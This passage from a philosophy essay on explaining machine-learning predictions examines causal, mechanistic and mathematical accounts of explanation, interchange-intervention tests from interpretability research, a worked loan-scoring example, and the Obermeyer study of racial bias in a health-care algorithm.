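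Páez objects to the deductive-nomological version because Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a description of a trained network is a long list of particular facts about its weights. This is correct, but it doesn't apply to accounts of explanation that need no laws. Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would predict equally well. That problem concerns whether the training data single out one setting, and the developer can still read the weights from the file once training is over. An applicant is unable to read them only because the bank keeps the file private.

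The objection to the inductive-statistical version is stronger. Hempel meant this model to explain individual events, but Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain a network's accuracy. As Páez says, knowing that a network is reliable does not explain how it reached a particular label.

Páez's main objection to the two causal accounts is that talk of causes inside a network is "purely analogical". The network is a mathematical object, and numbers don't carry marks through space. The computer that runs it does contain causal processes, but each run may use different physical elements, and no one could match them to the mathematical steps. Páez concludes there is no genuine mechanism to describe.

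Whether Páez's argument succeeds depends on what "cause" means in a theory of mechanisms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several options. If causes must transmit a physical quantity such as energy, Páez is right about the abstract network. On Woodward's interventionist view, which some mechanists adopt, a hidden unit counts as a cause because an engineer can change the output by overwriting the unit's stored value. Páez grants that a theory of this kind would suit machine learning better. Biologists describe one mechanism for making a protein even though a cell uses different molecules each time, so the fact that each run of a network uses different physical elements is weak evidence against a mechanism.

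In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya raises a narrower challenge, accepting the verdict on all four accounts but adding a fifth, Philip Kitcher's unificationism. For Kitcher, science explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, yield the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides, with only the masses, positions and velocities to fill in. The patterns must also be *stringent*, meaning that they tightly limit what may fill the blanks. The mammogram network is stringent, because only pixel values can go into its first layer, but it yields conclusions only about breast tissue, and its premises include every weight. Prasetya concludes that it is not explainable in Kitcher's sense.

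Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation that unifies little is still an explanation, though an unimpressive one. They also argue that unification is a property of whole theories, and that the science of AI achieves some of it: researchers use gradient descent to analyse many systems, and a network with the same design as the mammogram network can sort everyday images into over 1,000 categories. This second argument changes what is being explained. Gradient descent helps explain how networks in general acquire their weights, but a patient who asks about one mammogram wants to know why that mammogram got its label.

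Both sides agree that it is better to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable than whether they are. Prasetya also says that a small set of principles from which someone could derive the mammogram network's weights would answer the complaint that explaining the network takes too many premises, though not the complaint that the conclusions are too narrow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have the related aim of finding a short algorithm that does what the weights do.

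### Looking for the parts of a network

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define *mechanistic interpretability* as the study of a network's inner computations in order to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. They report that it has been compared to working out the source code of a compiled program. Some researchers only observe the network, for example by recording which images make a neuron respond most. Others intervene by changing or deleting a component and measuring the effect on the output. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends coordinating such methods, as life scientists do when they study an organism.

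The basic part is called a *feature*, which here means an interpretable property that the network encodes internally, rather than an input such as income. In an image network, one feature may respond to curves. A *circuit* is a group of linked features that carries out a task, such as combining curves into a more complex shape. Single neurons often make poor parts because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features that correspond to particular patterns of activity across many neurons.

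In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn that "feature" sometimes refers to a component of the network and sometimes to what the component represents. Philosophers call these the *vehicle* and the *content*. In the loan model, the vehicle is the hidden unit max(0, missed payments − 1), and its content is the number of missed payments after the first. A researcher can find a vehicle without knowing its content, as when deleting a neuron changes an answer for no obvious reason.

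Philosophers disagree about what counts as a part of a mechanism. Glennan proposed a strict test, that one should in principle be able to take the part out and study its properties in another setting. The loan model's hidden unit passes, since it would still count missed payments beyond the first if the bank put it into another formula. A weaker standard requires only that a part's components interact more strongly with each other than with the rest of the system. Under the weakest standard, a part is anything that makes an intelligible contribution to the phenomenon.

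Interpretability researchers often assume that a network has one correct set of parts. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity down into features, but the number of features depends on the settings the researcher chooses. Many take this as a sign that the true features are still to be found. Williams and colleagues question the assumption by comparing networks with biology, where a neuron's firing is a step in a larger mechanism and is itself produced by a smaller one, the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is the real one, and researchers choose between them according to their purpose. But that purpose settles only how much detail to include, and researchers still need a test to show that a proposed set of parts, at whatever level, matches what the network does.

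### Testing a proposed mechanism by swapping values

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start from the observation that, in a sense, people already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network. They want to know when a simpler algorithm is a faithful account of those facts. Their answer is that the algorithm and the network must respond in the same way to matching interventions. The basic test has five steps:

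1. Propose an algorithm with intermediate variables that a person can understand.
2. Match each variable to a part of the network.
3. Choose a *base* input and a *source* input, and record the value that the variable and its matching part each take on the source.
4. Run the algorithm and the network on the base input, but replace the variable and the matching part with their recorded values.
5. Compare the two outputs.

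The swap in step 4 is called an *interchange intervention*. If the outputs agree for every possible swap, the algorithm is an *abstraction* of the network. In practice this rarely happens, so researchers report the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree, called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts each agreement as one piece of evidence for the proposed algorithm.

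In the loan example, suppose someone proposes that the model counts the missed payments after the first and then subtracts two points for each. The hidden unit is the natural match for this count. Its value is 2 for the declined applicant and 0 for A. Replacing the applicant's value with A's and leaving everything else unchanged gives z = 4 − 0 + 0.4 − 4 = 0.4, which is an approval. The proposed algorithm gives the same result.

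An engineer could also have flipped the output by changing the missed-payments field. The swap becomes useful when two models behave identically on every input. Suppose another bank uses the formula

z = 0.1·income − 2·missed payments − 2·max(0, 1 − missed payments) + 0.2·years at address − 2

This gives every applicant the same score as the original. But its hidden unit, max(0, 1 − missed payments), is 1 for people with no missed payments and 0 for everyone else, so it detects clean records. The table shows the results of matching the algorithm's count to each bank's hidden unit.

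| Base | Value taken from | Algorithm and first bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | A | approve (0.4) | decline (−5.6) |
| The applicant | C | decline (−3.6) | decline (−3.6) |
| A | The applicant | decline (−1) | approve (5) |
| A | C | decline (−1) | approve (5) |
| C | The applicant | approve (0.4) | approve (0.4) |
| C | A | approve (4.4) | decline (−1.6) |

The algorithm scores six out of six for the first bank and two out of six for the second. Even those two agreements are uninformative, because the applicant and C have the same number of missed payments and the swap changes nothing. A tester who mostly paired people with similar records would give the wrong mechanism a high score. Geiger and colleagues therefore define accuracy relative to a probability distribution over swaps, and a reported accuracy means little unless the reader knows which swaps were used.

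The difference between the banks matters to anyone who wants to edit the models. Fixing the hidden unit at 0 would stop the first bank from penalising missed payments, whereas at the second it would give two extra points to people with clean records. It makes no difference to the applicant, whose refusal and whose options for reversing it are the same at both banks. (Zerilli argues more generally that people affected by a prediction don't need internal detail, an objection that belongs with explanations by beliefs and goals.)

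In large networks, there may be no single neuron that matches a variable. Geiger and colleagues extend the test to variables spread across many neurons. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) credits an automated search for such matches with making the method practical for large language models.

### Tracing single answers in language models

The interpretability company Goodfire published an example in which Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights, answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the film's villain. When researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

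Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much such a result proves. The study used smaller language models, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights, and groups of 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 possible subsets. Its main experiment used 20 questions that take two steps to answer, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. In an interchange intervention, Yavuz copied the neurons' values from the first-step question, whose answer is "France", into the run on the full question. If the neurons carry the intermediate step, the answer should shift from "Paris" to "France".

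Three models attempted the 20 questions, and 32 of the 60 attempts were good enough to analyse. The swap made the model favour the intermediate answer in 28 of the 32 cases, and in 26 the text it generated began with that answer. In the four cases where the swap failed, no subset of the 12 neurons was enough. Swapping random neurons never worked. But the neurons carried more than the intermediate answer. Copying in values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the correct answer's lead, so part of the swap's effect was disruption. The groups of neurons also worked on rephrasings of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions, which would count against them on Glennan's test for parts.

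Another experiment shows how deleting neurons can mislead researchers about what those neurons store. Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. The correct answer's lead fell by 27%, while deleting random neurons had almost no effect. This drop doesn't show that the 12 neurons store facts about capitals, because their values were nearly the same for every question. Replacing them with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect.

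The loan formula adds a fixed term of −4 to every score, so the term carries no information about the applicant. Deleting it would raise the applicant's score to 0.4 and produce an approval, but replacing it with A's fixed term would change nothing. Deletion alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the fixed term is the reason for this refusal.

Yavuz did not map the connections between the neurons. So even the successful cases identify some parts but not how they are organised, which a full mechanistic explanation would also need to show.

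### Whether a network has one mechanism

In 17 of Yavuz's 28 successful cases, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each shift the answer alone. This was more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results. The two groups can belong to one mechanism rather than two rival ones. In the loan refusal, for example, changing any one of income, missed payments or years at the address would flip the output, and all three belong to one formula.

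Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a more serious conflict in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained tiny networks on logical tasks such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. These are different algorithms, so a claim about which one a network uses ought to be right or wrong.

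The researchers enumerated the possible explanations of one small XOR network in two ways. First they tested every possible subnetwork and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85, and each could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. Then they took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for parts that matched them. Both algorithms passed the interchange test with perfect accuracy, and there were 159 perfect matches in all.

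This is partly because someone has to decide which activity levels of a neuron stand for 0 and which for 1. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activity is 0, 1 or 2. With the same weights, the neuron computes "at least one input" if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and "both inputs" if only 2 does.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues could not enumerate the explanations for larger networks, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of one trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

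Some of these circuits may be less of a problem than they seem. A subnetwork that can compute XOR once everything else is removed may not be what computes it in the full network, just as Billy's rock could have broken the bottle but didn't. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because the researchers found them by intervening in the complete network. The pluralism of Williams and colleagues does not remove the conflict either. They allow several explanations at different levels or for different purposes, whereas Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the standard of simplification fixed.

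Páez's worry about identifiability therefore has some force when applied to algorithms instead of weights. A developer can read every weight without being able to tell which of two algorithms the network runs. Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to prefer the smallest circuit, but this does not single out one explanation, and an extra node would be an odd reason to reject a rival. A stricter test could require an explanation to account for everything in the network, including the parts outside the circuit. Another option is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions. This would satisfy an engineer, but not someone who wanted to know which algorithm had produced a refusal.

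### When a true mechanism is too large to help

Erasmus and colleagues would call a complete list of a network's weights and connections an explanation, however long it was. Under a more useful standard, which Páez suggests based on work on scientific understanding, people understand something if they can use what they know about it, for instance to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Whether a mechanism is too large then depends on whether a particular person can use it to answer such questions, rather than on a fixed number of parts. A loan applicant could not answer any of them from a list of weights, although a computer could answer them all.

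New mechanists limit detail by letting a description of a mechanism "bottom out" at the level that a field treats as unproblematic. This is why Erasmus and colleagues stop at nodes and layers and leave out the computer's circuitry. But only engineers treat nodes and layers as unproblematic, so an explanation for an applicant would have to bottom out at something like "missed payments after the first".

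Geiger and colleagues show that one can get from the detailed level to a simpler one by combining three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. In the loan model, income and years at the address can merge into "points in favour", and the penalty and the fixed term into "points against". The applicant has 4.4 points in favour and 8 against. For every applicant, the model outputs "approve" whenever the points in favour at least equal the points against.

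Merging values can shorten the explanation further. As in Strevens's trimming procedure, the applicant's "three missed payments" can become "more than one" if the other two inputs stay as they are. The declined applicant's mechanism then has a single yes-or-no part. This mechanism fails for C, who is approved with three missed payments but whose score would fall to −1.6 with a fourth. An explanation short enough for one applicant may therefore be too narrow for an auditor who has to check the whole model.

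A large network may have no useful simplification. Méloux and colleagues note that mechanistic interpretability assumes that a simpler algorithm can explain the network's behaviour and that a small part of the network carries it out. Researchers can often remove much of a network with little loss of performance, which gives this assumption some support, but the smaller network can still be far too large for anyone to follow. If no short algorithm passes the swap test for a given prediction, the only true mechanism left is the full computation, which would not help a person say why the model made that prediction.

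## Explaining a prediction by mathematics and design

People can sometimes explain what a system does without following its workings. Suppose a mother has 23 stones and three children, and fails every time she tries to share the stones equally without breaking any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3, so no way of handing out the stones would work. This explains her failure without the need to trace each stone from her hand to a child's.

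The bridges of Königsberg are another example. In 1735 the town had seven bridges joining four pieces of land, and nobody had managed to cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. The mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out why. Walkers who pass through a piece of land use one bridge to arrive and another to leave. Every piece of land therefore needs an even number of bridges, except the ones where the walk starts and ends. In Königsberg one piece had five bridges and the other three had three, so the walk was impossible.

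Many philosophers count these as *non-causal explanations*, which explain by something other than causes. An explanation can use mathematics and still be causal, because mathematics is also a good way to keep track of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of astronomers who use mathematics to explain why Halley's comet has a 75-year orbit. On the causal view, the sum that gives the declined applicant −3.6 is also a causal explanation, since it describes how three inputs produce an output.

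### Lange on explanation by constraint

Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, gives the example of a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children because 23 is not divisible by 3. Lange argues that this fact explains her failure by showing that it was necessary in a stronger sense than any causal law could make it. 23 would still not be divisible by 3 even if gravity had followed a different law and the planets had moved differently. Philosophers call this *explanation by constraint* because the mathematical fact limits what any causal process could do.

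Such an explanation may still mention causes. Having 23 strawberries is a cause of the mother's failure by Woodward's test, because with 24 she would have succeeded. Lange accepts this but argues that the number explains her failure because it is part of the task in question, not because it is a cause. Similarly, anyone who asks about Königsberg assumes that the bridges stay in place. If one had collapsed during a walk, that walk would not have counted as an attempt.

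Lange argues that only a constraint can explain some similarities. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, has at least four resting positions. A physicist can find these positions for a particular double pendulum by calculating the forces, which gives a causal explanation. Lange also derives the minimum of four from the shape of the space of possible positions, which is the same for every double pendulum. Separate force calculations for a plain double pendulum and one with uneven weights and springs make it look like a coincidence that both have at least four resting positions, but the second derivation identifies what they have in common.

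Lange's honeycomb example is the most useful for machine learning. Bees build hexagonal cells, supposedly because natural selection favoured bees that used less wax and, by a mathematical theorem, hexagons divide a flat area into equal cells with the least total wall. Lange classes this explanation as causal, even though it relies on a theorem, because it describes how selection acted on bees. The theorem alone answers the narrower question of why no other division of a flat comb into equal cells would use less wax. Training resembles natural selection in favouring weights with a low loss, so the same distinction between causal and mathematical explanations applies.

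### A constraint on the loan model

The loan formula multiplies income by 0.1. If someone's income rises by d thousand and nothing else changes, then

new z = old z + 0.1·d

Since 0.1 is positive, a rise in income alone raises the score. An approved applicant's score was already at least 0, so it stays at least 0, and the approval cannot become a refusal. An auditor who finds no such refusal among a million applicants can explain why without examining any individual applicant.

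The same explanation applies to the other bank's formula from the discussion of mechanisms, which had a different hidden unit, and to any network in which the score never falls as income rises. Working through each model separately would hide what they have in common, as it would with the pendulums.

The word "alone" matters because a rise in income can come with other changes that lower the score. Someone with an income of 74, three missed payments and four years at the address scores 7.4 − 4 + 0.8 − 4 = 0.2, and the bank approves the application. If this person moves to another city for a job that pays 78, the years at the address drop to zero, the score becomes 7.8 − 4 + 0 − 4 = −0.2, and the bank refuses. The constraint does not explain the original applicant's refusal, because it would also hold if the bank had approved that application.

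Whether this explanation is non-causal depends on the question asked. Someone who asks why this formula never penalises a rise in income alone takes the positive weight as given, like the position of the bridges. But if they ask why this bank's system never does so, the weight also needs explaining, and its causes lie in old loan records or a developer's decision.

Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, think this freedom undermines Lange's whole account. They argue that he produces mathematical explanations by moving causal facts from the answer into the question. They also find his classification inconsistent. There are always two opposite points on the equator with the same temperature, and Lange counts the explanation as mathematical even though it assumes that temperature varies continuously. A gas spreading from a point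 forms a bell curve, and he counts that explanation as causal because it assumes that the gas spreads symmetrically. Both assumptions are facts about the physical world. Jha and colleagues conclude that either every suitably rephrased application of mathematics is a mathematical explanation, or none is.

They are right that rephrasing can change the classification. But it also changes what someone wants to know, and people do ask the narrower questions. An auditor who has the formula may well want to know why no counterexample turns up, and the history of the weight would not help. Andersen makes the related point in *Complements, Not Competitors* that a finer description of the explanandum brings out causal and mathematical explanations that complement each other.

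### Nora's rejection

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh brings mathematics into the explanation of individual predictions. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, imagines Nora, a competent candidate whose job application a company's hiring system rejects. The system is a deep network that predicts job performance from the details in a CV. Kasirzadeh lists six kinds of explanation for the rejection. Three of them concern Nora's features:

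- **Correlational:** which of her features are associated with the output.
- **Causal and counterfactual:** which of her features the output depends on.
- **Example-based:** how she compares with others, such as Aron, who has a similar CV but stayed longer in earlier jobs, and who got the job.

The other three concern the design of the system:

- **Mathematical and optimality:** how the system learns, including the loss function that training minimises.
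- **Representational:** which features the designers chose to describe a candidate, and how they measured them.
- **Training data:** which past cases the system learned from.

Kasirzadeh argues that the mathematical design must partly explain the rejection because it determines how the system processes data. With a different loss function, Nora might have got the job. Other design choices matter too. For instance, a system trained only on applicants under 24 would have learned different patterns. The earlier *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) calls the mathematical structure, the statistics and the optimisation "non-causal elements" of the decision. It draws an analogy with a hospital's nurse schedule, which is partly explained by the optimisation algorithm that produced it.

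These facts help explain Nora's rejection, but the argument does not show that they explain it non-causally. To say that another loss function might have changed the output is to say that the choice of loss function makes a difference, which is Woodward's test for a cause. An engineer could change the loss function, keep everything else the same, retrain the network and see whether Nora is still rejected. Poor design is a good causal explanation of another of Kasirzadeh's examples, the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, in which the aircraft's stability system relied on a faulty sensor and kept pushing the nose down.

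### Separating causes from constraints in a design

The honeycomb distinction can separate the causal part of a design explanation from the mathematical part. Suppose Nora's system predicts how long candidates will stay, and the company hires anyone predicted to stay at least two years. Three past employees had CVs identical to hers and stayed for 1, 1 and 7 years. Suppose also that the network is flexible enough to fit the best prediction for each CV separately.

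If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the average, 3 years, and Nora gets the job. She doesn't get it if the loss is the absolute error, because the best prediction is then the middle value, 1 year. A company that used the absolute error could cite its choice of loss function as one cause of her rejection, along with the three old records and the two-year threshold.

A narrower question is why predicting 1 gives a smaller total absolute error than predicting 3 for these records. Moving the prediction from 1 to 3 brings it two years closer to one employee's value and takes it two years further from each of the other two, so the total error rises from 6 to 8. No designer could have changed that, and it is as good a mathematical explanation as the one about the strawberries. It explains the actual output only insofar as training finds the best prediction. The mathematical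 explanation of honeycombs has the same limitation, since, as Lange notes, real three-dimensional cells use slightly more wax than necessary.

Kasirzadeh also appeals to the equations of backpropagation, the method that calculates the slopes used in training. Mathematicians can prove these equations correct, but the proof applies equally to Nora and Aron, so it can't explain why the system treated them differently. The proof also doesn't guarantee an accurate model, because training can use correct slopes and still produce a poor one.

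The choice of features is a cause by the same test as the loss function, but it also constrains the model's predictions. A model that computes a fixed function must give the same output to any two people with the same inputs. In one version of Nora's story, she has shown great autonomy in overcoming difficult circumstances, and no input records this. No loss function, training set or number of layers would let the model distinguish her from someone with the same CV and an easier life. Two loan applicants with the same three inputs also get the same score, even if one was in hospital when the payments fell due and the other forgot. Of all the design explanations, this one is closest to the mathematical explanation in the case of the Königsberg bridges.

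### A health-care algorithm trained to predict cost

Design explanations can be valuable even when they are causal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial system that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualify automatically, and those above the 55th are referred to their doctor, who considers them for the program. The study compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital with the patients' later health.

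At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 among White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

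The cause was the label, because the developers wanted to find patients who needed care but trained the system to predict what patients would cost. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, who at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and $4,995 a year, respectively. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers attribute to barriers such as poverty and to the way the health system treats Black patients.

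To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
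| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the inputs and training process but used a label combining health and cost. By their measure, this reduced the bias by 84%.

Explaining a single patient's score by the model's inputs would probably have missed the problem. Race was not among the inputs, and the label never is, because it is what the model learns to predict. A doctor who asked why a patient scored low might have learned that the patient had few recorded treatments and low past costs, which would have been true of the model and looked harmless. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with a measure of health, and they could explain it because they had rare access to the system's training objective.

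Changing the label and retraining is an intervention, so this explanation is causal, but it also includes a constraint. If Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, a Black patient will generally be sicker than a White patient with the same expected cost. A score that predicts cost accurately for both groups must therefore understate the needs of Black patients. A bigger network or more data would have predicted cost better without removing the bias.

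### Buijsman's argument that models have no causes

Kasirzadeh adds non-causal explanations to causal ones. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that every explanation of a model's behaviour is non-causal, including one that cites the applicant's missed payments. The argument has four steps:

1. A trained model is a mathematical object. Textbooks introduce it as a function that some procedure fits to pairs of inputs and outputs, and explainable AI tries to make that function understandable.
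2. A model is also software, and software is abstract. One program can run on many computers, so it is not identical to anything in a particular computer. It is a specification that people create for a purpose.
3. Abstract objects have no causes or effects. Strictly speaking, then, there are no causes in a model, although there are causes in the computer that runs it.
4. The output still depends on the input, because a different input could have given a different output. An explanation can describe this *counterfactual dependence* without calling it causal.

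Buijsman applied Woodward's causal account to machine learning in 2022, and the new view keeps most of that account. Changing the applicant's missed payments from 3 to 1 still meets the four conditions on interventions if we replace "causes" with "determines" in them. Mechanists can make a similar change by describing mathematical operations instead of activities.

One difficulty is that mathematical truths could not have been otherwise. Given the applicant's inputs, the formula must give −3.6, just as 2 + 2 must make 4. Philosophers usually say that "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in the possible situations most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, and the statement is true whatever B is. Buijsman adopts a proposal by Sam Baron and colleagues to consider impossible situations too, ranked by their similarity to ours.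 It can then be true that, if 23 had been divisible by 3, the mother would have succeeded, and false that she would have dropped the strawberries.

Few questions about predictions require us to consider impossible situations, which matter only when someone supposes that a theorem is false. To find out what the applicant's output would have been with one missed payment, we put a different input into the same formula, and no mathematical truth has to change. Buijsman evaluates such counterfactuals in the same way.

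The direction of explanation is a harder problem, because mathematical relations can be followed either way. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's account fails to capture the direction of explanation in any of its own examples. If the mother has shared her strawberries equally among three children, arithmetic implies that she did not have 23, but the equal shares don't explain how many she had. Some philosophers answer that the dependence is definite in only one direction. A given input fixes the output, but an approval could have come from a higher income, fewer missed payments or more years at the address. Buijsman finds this answer inadequate because enough extra detail makes the reverse direction definite too. If only income may change, and by as little as possible, an approval corresponds to an income of exactly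 76.

Buijsman's own answer relies on the order of execution. Any computer that runs the model needs the inputs before it can calculate the output, and overwriting the output leaves the inputs unchanged. This gives the right direction, but the order comes from the causal order of events in physical computers, so a view on which models have no causes has to rely on causes in computers to settle which way explanations run. Buijsman accepts this, and concedes that the answer does not work for constraints, which have no steps to execute and must get their direction from somewhere else.

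Constraints are still the strongest part of Buijsman's case. One example is a theorem about fairness. Suppose a test for a disease has to meet three conditions: it flags the same share of people in two groups, it catches the same share of carriers in each, and it clears the same share of non-carriers in each. If a fraction b of a group are carriers, and the test flags a fraction t of carriers and f of non-carriers, then

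share flagged = b·t + (1 − b)·f

Suppose the test flags 80% of carriers (t) and 10% of non-carriers (f) in both groups. If half of one group and a fifth of the other are carriers, the test flags 45% of the first group and 24% of the second. These two shares can be equal only if the groups have equal proportions of carriers or if t equals f, which would make the test useless. A developer who has retrained a model many times without making t, f and the flagged share each equal across the groups can learn from this why every attempt failed and why more retraining won't help.

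Buijsman's other example is less convincing. Large networks have enough weights to memorise their training data, yet they often do well on new cases. According to the *information bottleneck* theory, a network first stores more and more information about the inputs during training, then discards what it does not need to predict the output. A trade-off between compression and accuracy may be a mathematical constraint on every learning method. But the claim that networks would have done worse without the second phase of training is about the effect of a process, so it looks causal.

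### Whether anything practical depends on the dispute

Defenders of the causal view can answer that running software is a physical process. Electrical charges changed in the bank's computer, and "decline" appeared on a screen. The applicant wants that event explained, and it had causes. Erasmus and colleagues described their mammogram network this way. Buijsman accepts that the computer contains causes but thinks explainable AI is about the function the computer computes. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what needs to be explained.

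Formal tools can't settle the dispute in favor of causal explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out the standard way to treat a network as a structural causal model, with its layers supplying the equations. Karimi measures all explanations against such a model. But Buijsman can read the same equations as describing non-causal dependence.

Buijsman's view is least natural for explanations that cite training. Some face-recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because their training photographs mostly showed people with light skin, and more representative photographs narrowed the gap. Buijsman treats this too as counterfactual dependence rather than causation, but collecting photographs and running a training program are events that produced a file on a computer.

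Buijsman says the model and the computer give the same answers as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works. The dispute can therefore matter in practice when something goes wrong. Suppose a bug drops the last digit of A's income, so the computer reads 60 as 6. The score falls from 3 to 0.6 − 0 + 1 − 4 = −2.4, and the bank declines A. Only the bug can explain this refusal, because the formula approves A.

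Even without a bug, the formula and the program may differ. An income of 76 would bring the declined applicant to exactly 0, which is an approval, but computers round decimals. In standard double-precision arithmetic, evaluating the formula from left to right, a program that multiplies 76 by 0.1 ends with a tiny positive number and approves, while one that divides 76 by 10 ends with a tiny negative number and declines. Buijsman could fairly reply that these are two different mathematical functions, each of which explains its own output, but a bank that wants to explain a borderline refusal then has to find out which function its computer ran.

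When everything works, both views lead to the same explanations and tests, so an applicant doesn't need to know which view is right. No experiment could decide between them, because they imply the same result for every change to the input. To settle the matter, philosophers would have to agree on whether a request for an explanation is about an event or a function, and on whether abstract things that people make can have causes.

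### Grimsley's doubts about both kinds of account

In *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, Grimsley argues that causal accounts fail for deep networks, and that the non-causal accounts proposed so far are more promising but don't yet succeed. Grimsley rejects causal accounts because a network has too many connected units for anyone to intervene on one in isolation, so nobody can establish what depends on what.

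This is too pessimistic, because an engineer can overwrite any unit in a network, as Geiger and colleagues do in their swap tests. The change will affect later units, but Woodward's conditions for an intervention allow effects that run through the variable being changed. It is much harder to find units, or groups of units, that a person can interpret.

Grimsley then considers three non-causal alternatives. One is to widen the counterfactual theory of explanation to include non-causal dependence, as Buijsman later does. Grimsley thinks this might avoid the problems of causal accounts. But dropping the requirement that the dependence be causal would not help if nobody could find out what depends on what in a network.

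Another alternative is mathematical explanation of physical facts, as with the bridges. Grimsley objects that the diagram of the bridges clearly corresponds to the real town, whereas a network's calculations have no clear connection with the difference between strawberries and bananas. This is a problem for explaining why a classifier is right about fruit, but less of a problem for explaining why it gave a certain output. The objection does not affect constraints like the one on income in the loan example, because they follow from the function alone.

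The last alternative is to treat a model as an explanation, as scientists do when they use a simplified climate model to explain a feature of the real climate. Grimsley points out that a trained network is itself what needs explaining, and it is unclear how it could explain itself. But a second, simpler model could explain the network if it matched what the network does.

### Towards a mathematical theory of deep learning

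Grimsley blames the theories of explanation for these failures. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, think that what is missing is a theory of the networks, and that one is beginning to emerge. They say that the main obstacle is complexity and not opacity. What researchers lack is a simple account of how a network's layout, data, loss function and training rule interact. Simon and colleagues point to five kinds of progress:

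- simplified networks whose training mathematicians can work out exactly;
- limiting cases, such as infinitely wide networks, that are easier to analyse than real ones;
- simple empirical laws, such as those that relate a network's performance to its size and the amount of data;
- methods for separating the effects of settings such as the learning rate from the rest of training;
- patterns that recur across very different networks and tasks.

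They call the future theory *learning mechanics* and compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics would mainly explain how models come to be as they are. It might reduce the learning opacity that Stein and Raidl describe by letting people predict the rough results of training without running it. It might also supply the small set of widely applicable principles that Prasetya found missing.

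Such a theory would be mathematical, but much of it would probably still be causal in Lange's sense. It treats the weights as moving during training under forces from the data and the loss function, and Lange classes explanations that cite particular forces as causal. Leaving out detail would not make the theory non-causal, since many causal explanations do the same. The patterns that recur across networks are better candidates for non-causal explanation. If someone derived one of them from a feature that all the networks share, the result would resemble the explanation of the double pendulums.

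Simon and colleagues aim to describe averages and other broad statistics, deliberately giving up detail. They also expect the theory to fail for many small or hand-built models, which would include the one in the loan example. The theory might one day explain a large hiring network's error rate, but it would not explain why the network rejected Nora and accepted Aron.

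## Explaining why one prediction was made rather than another

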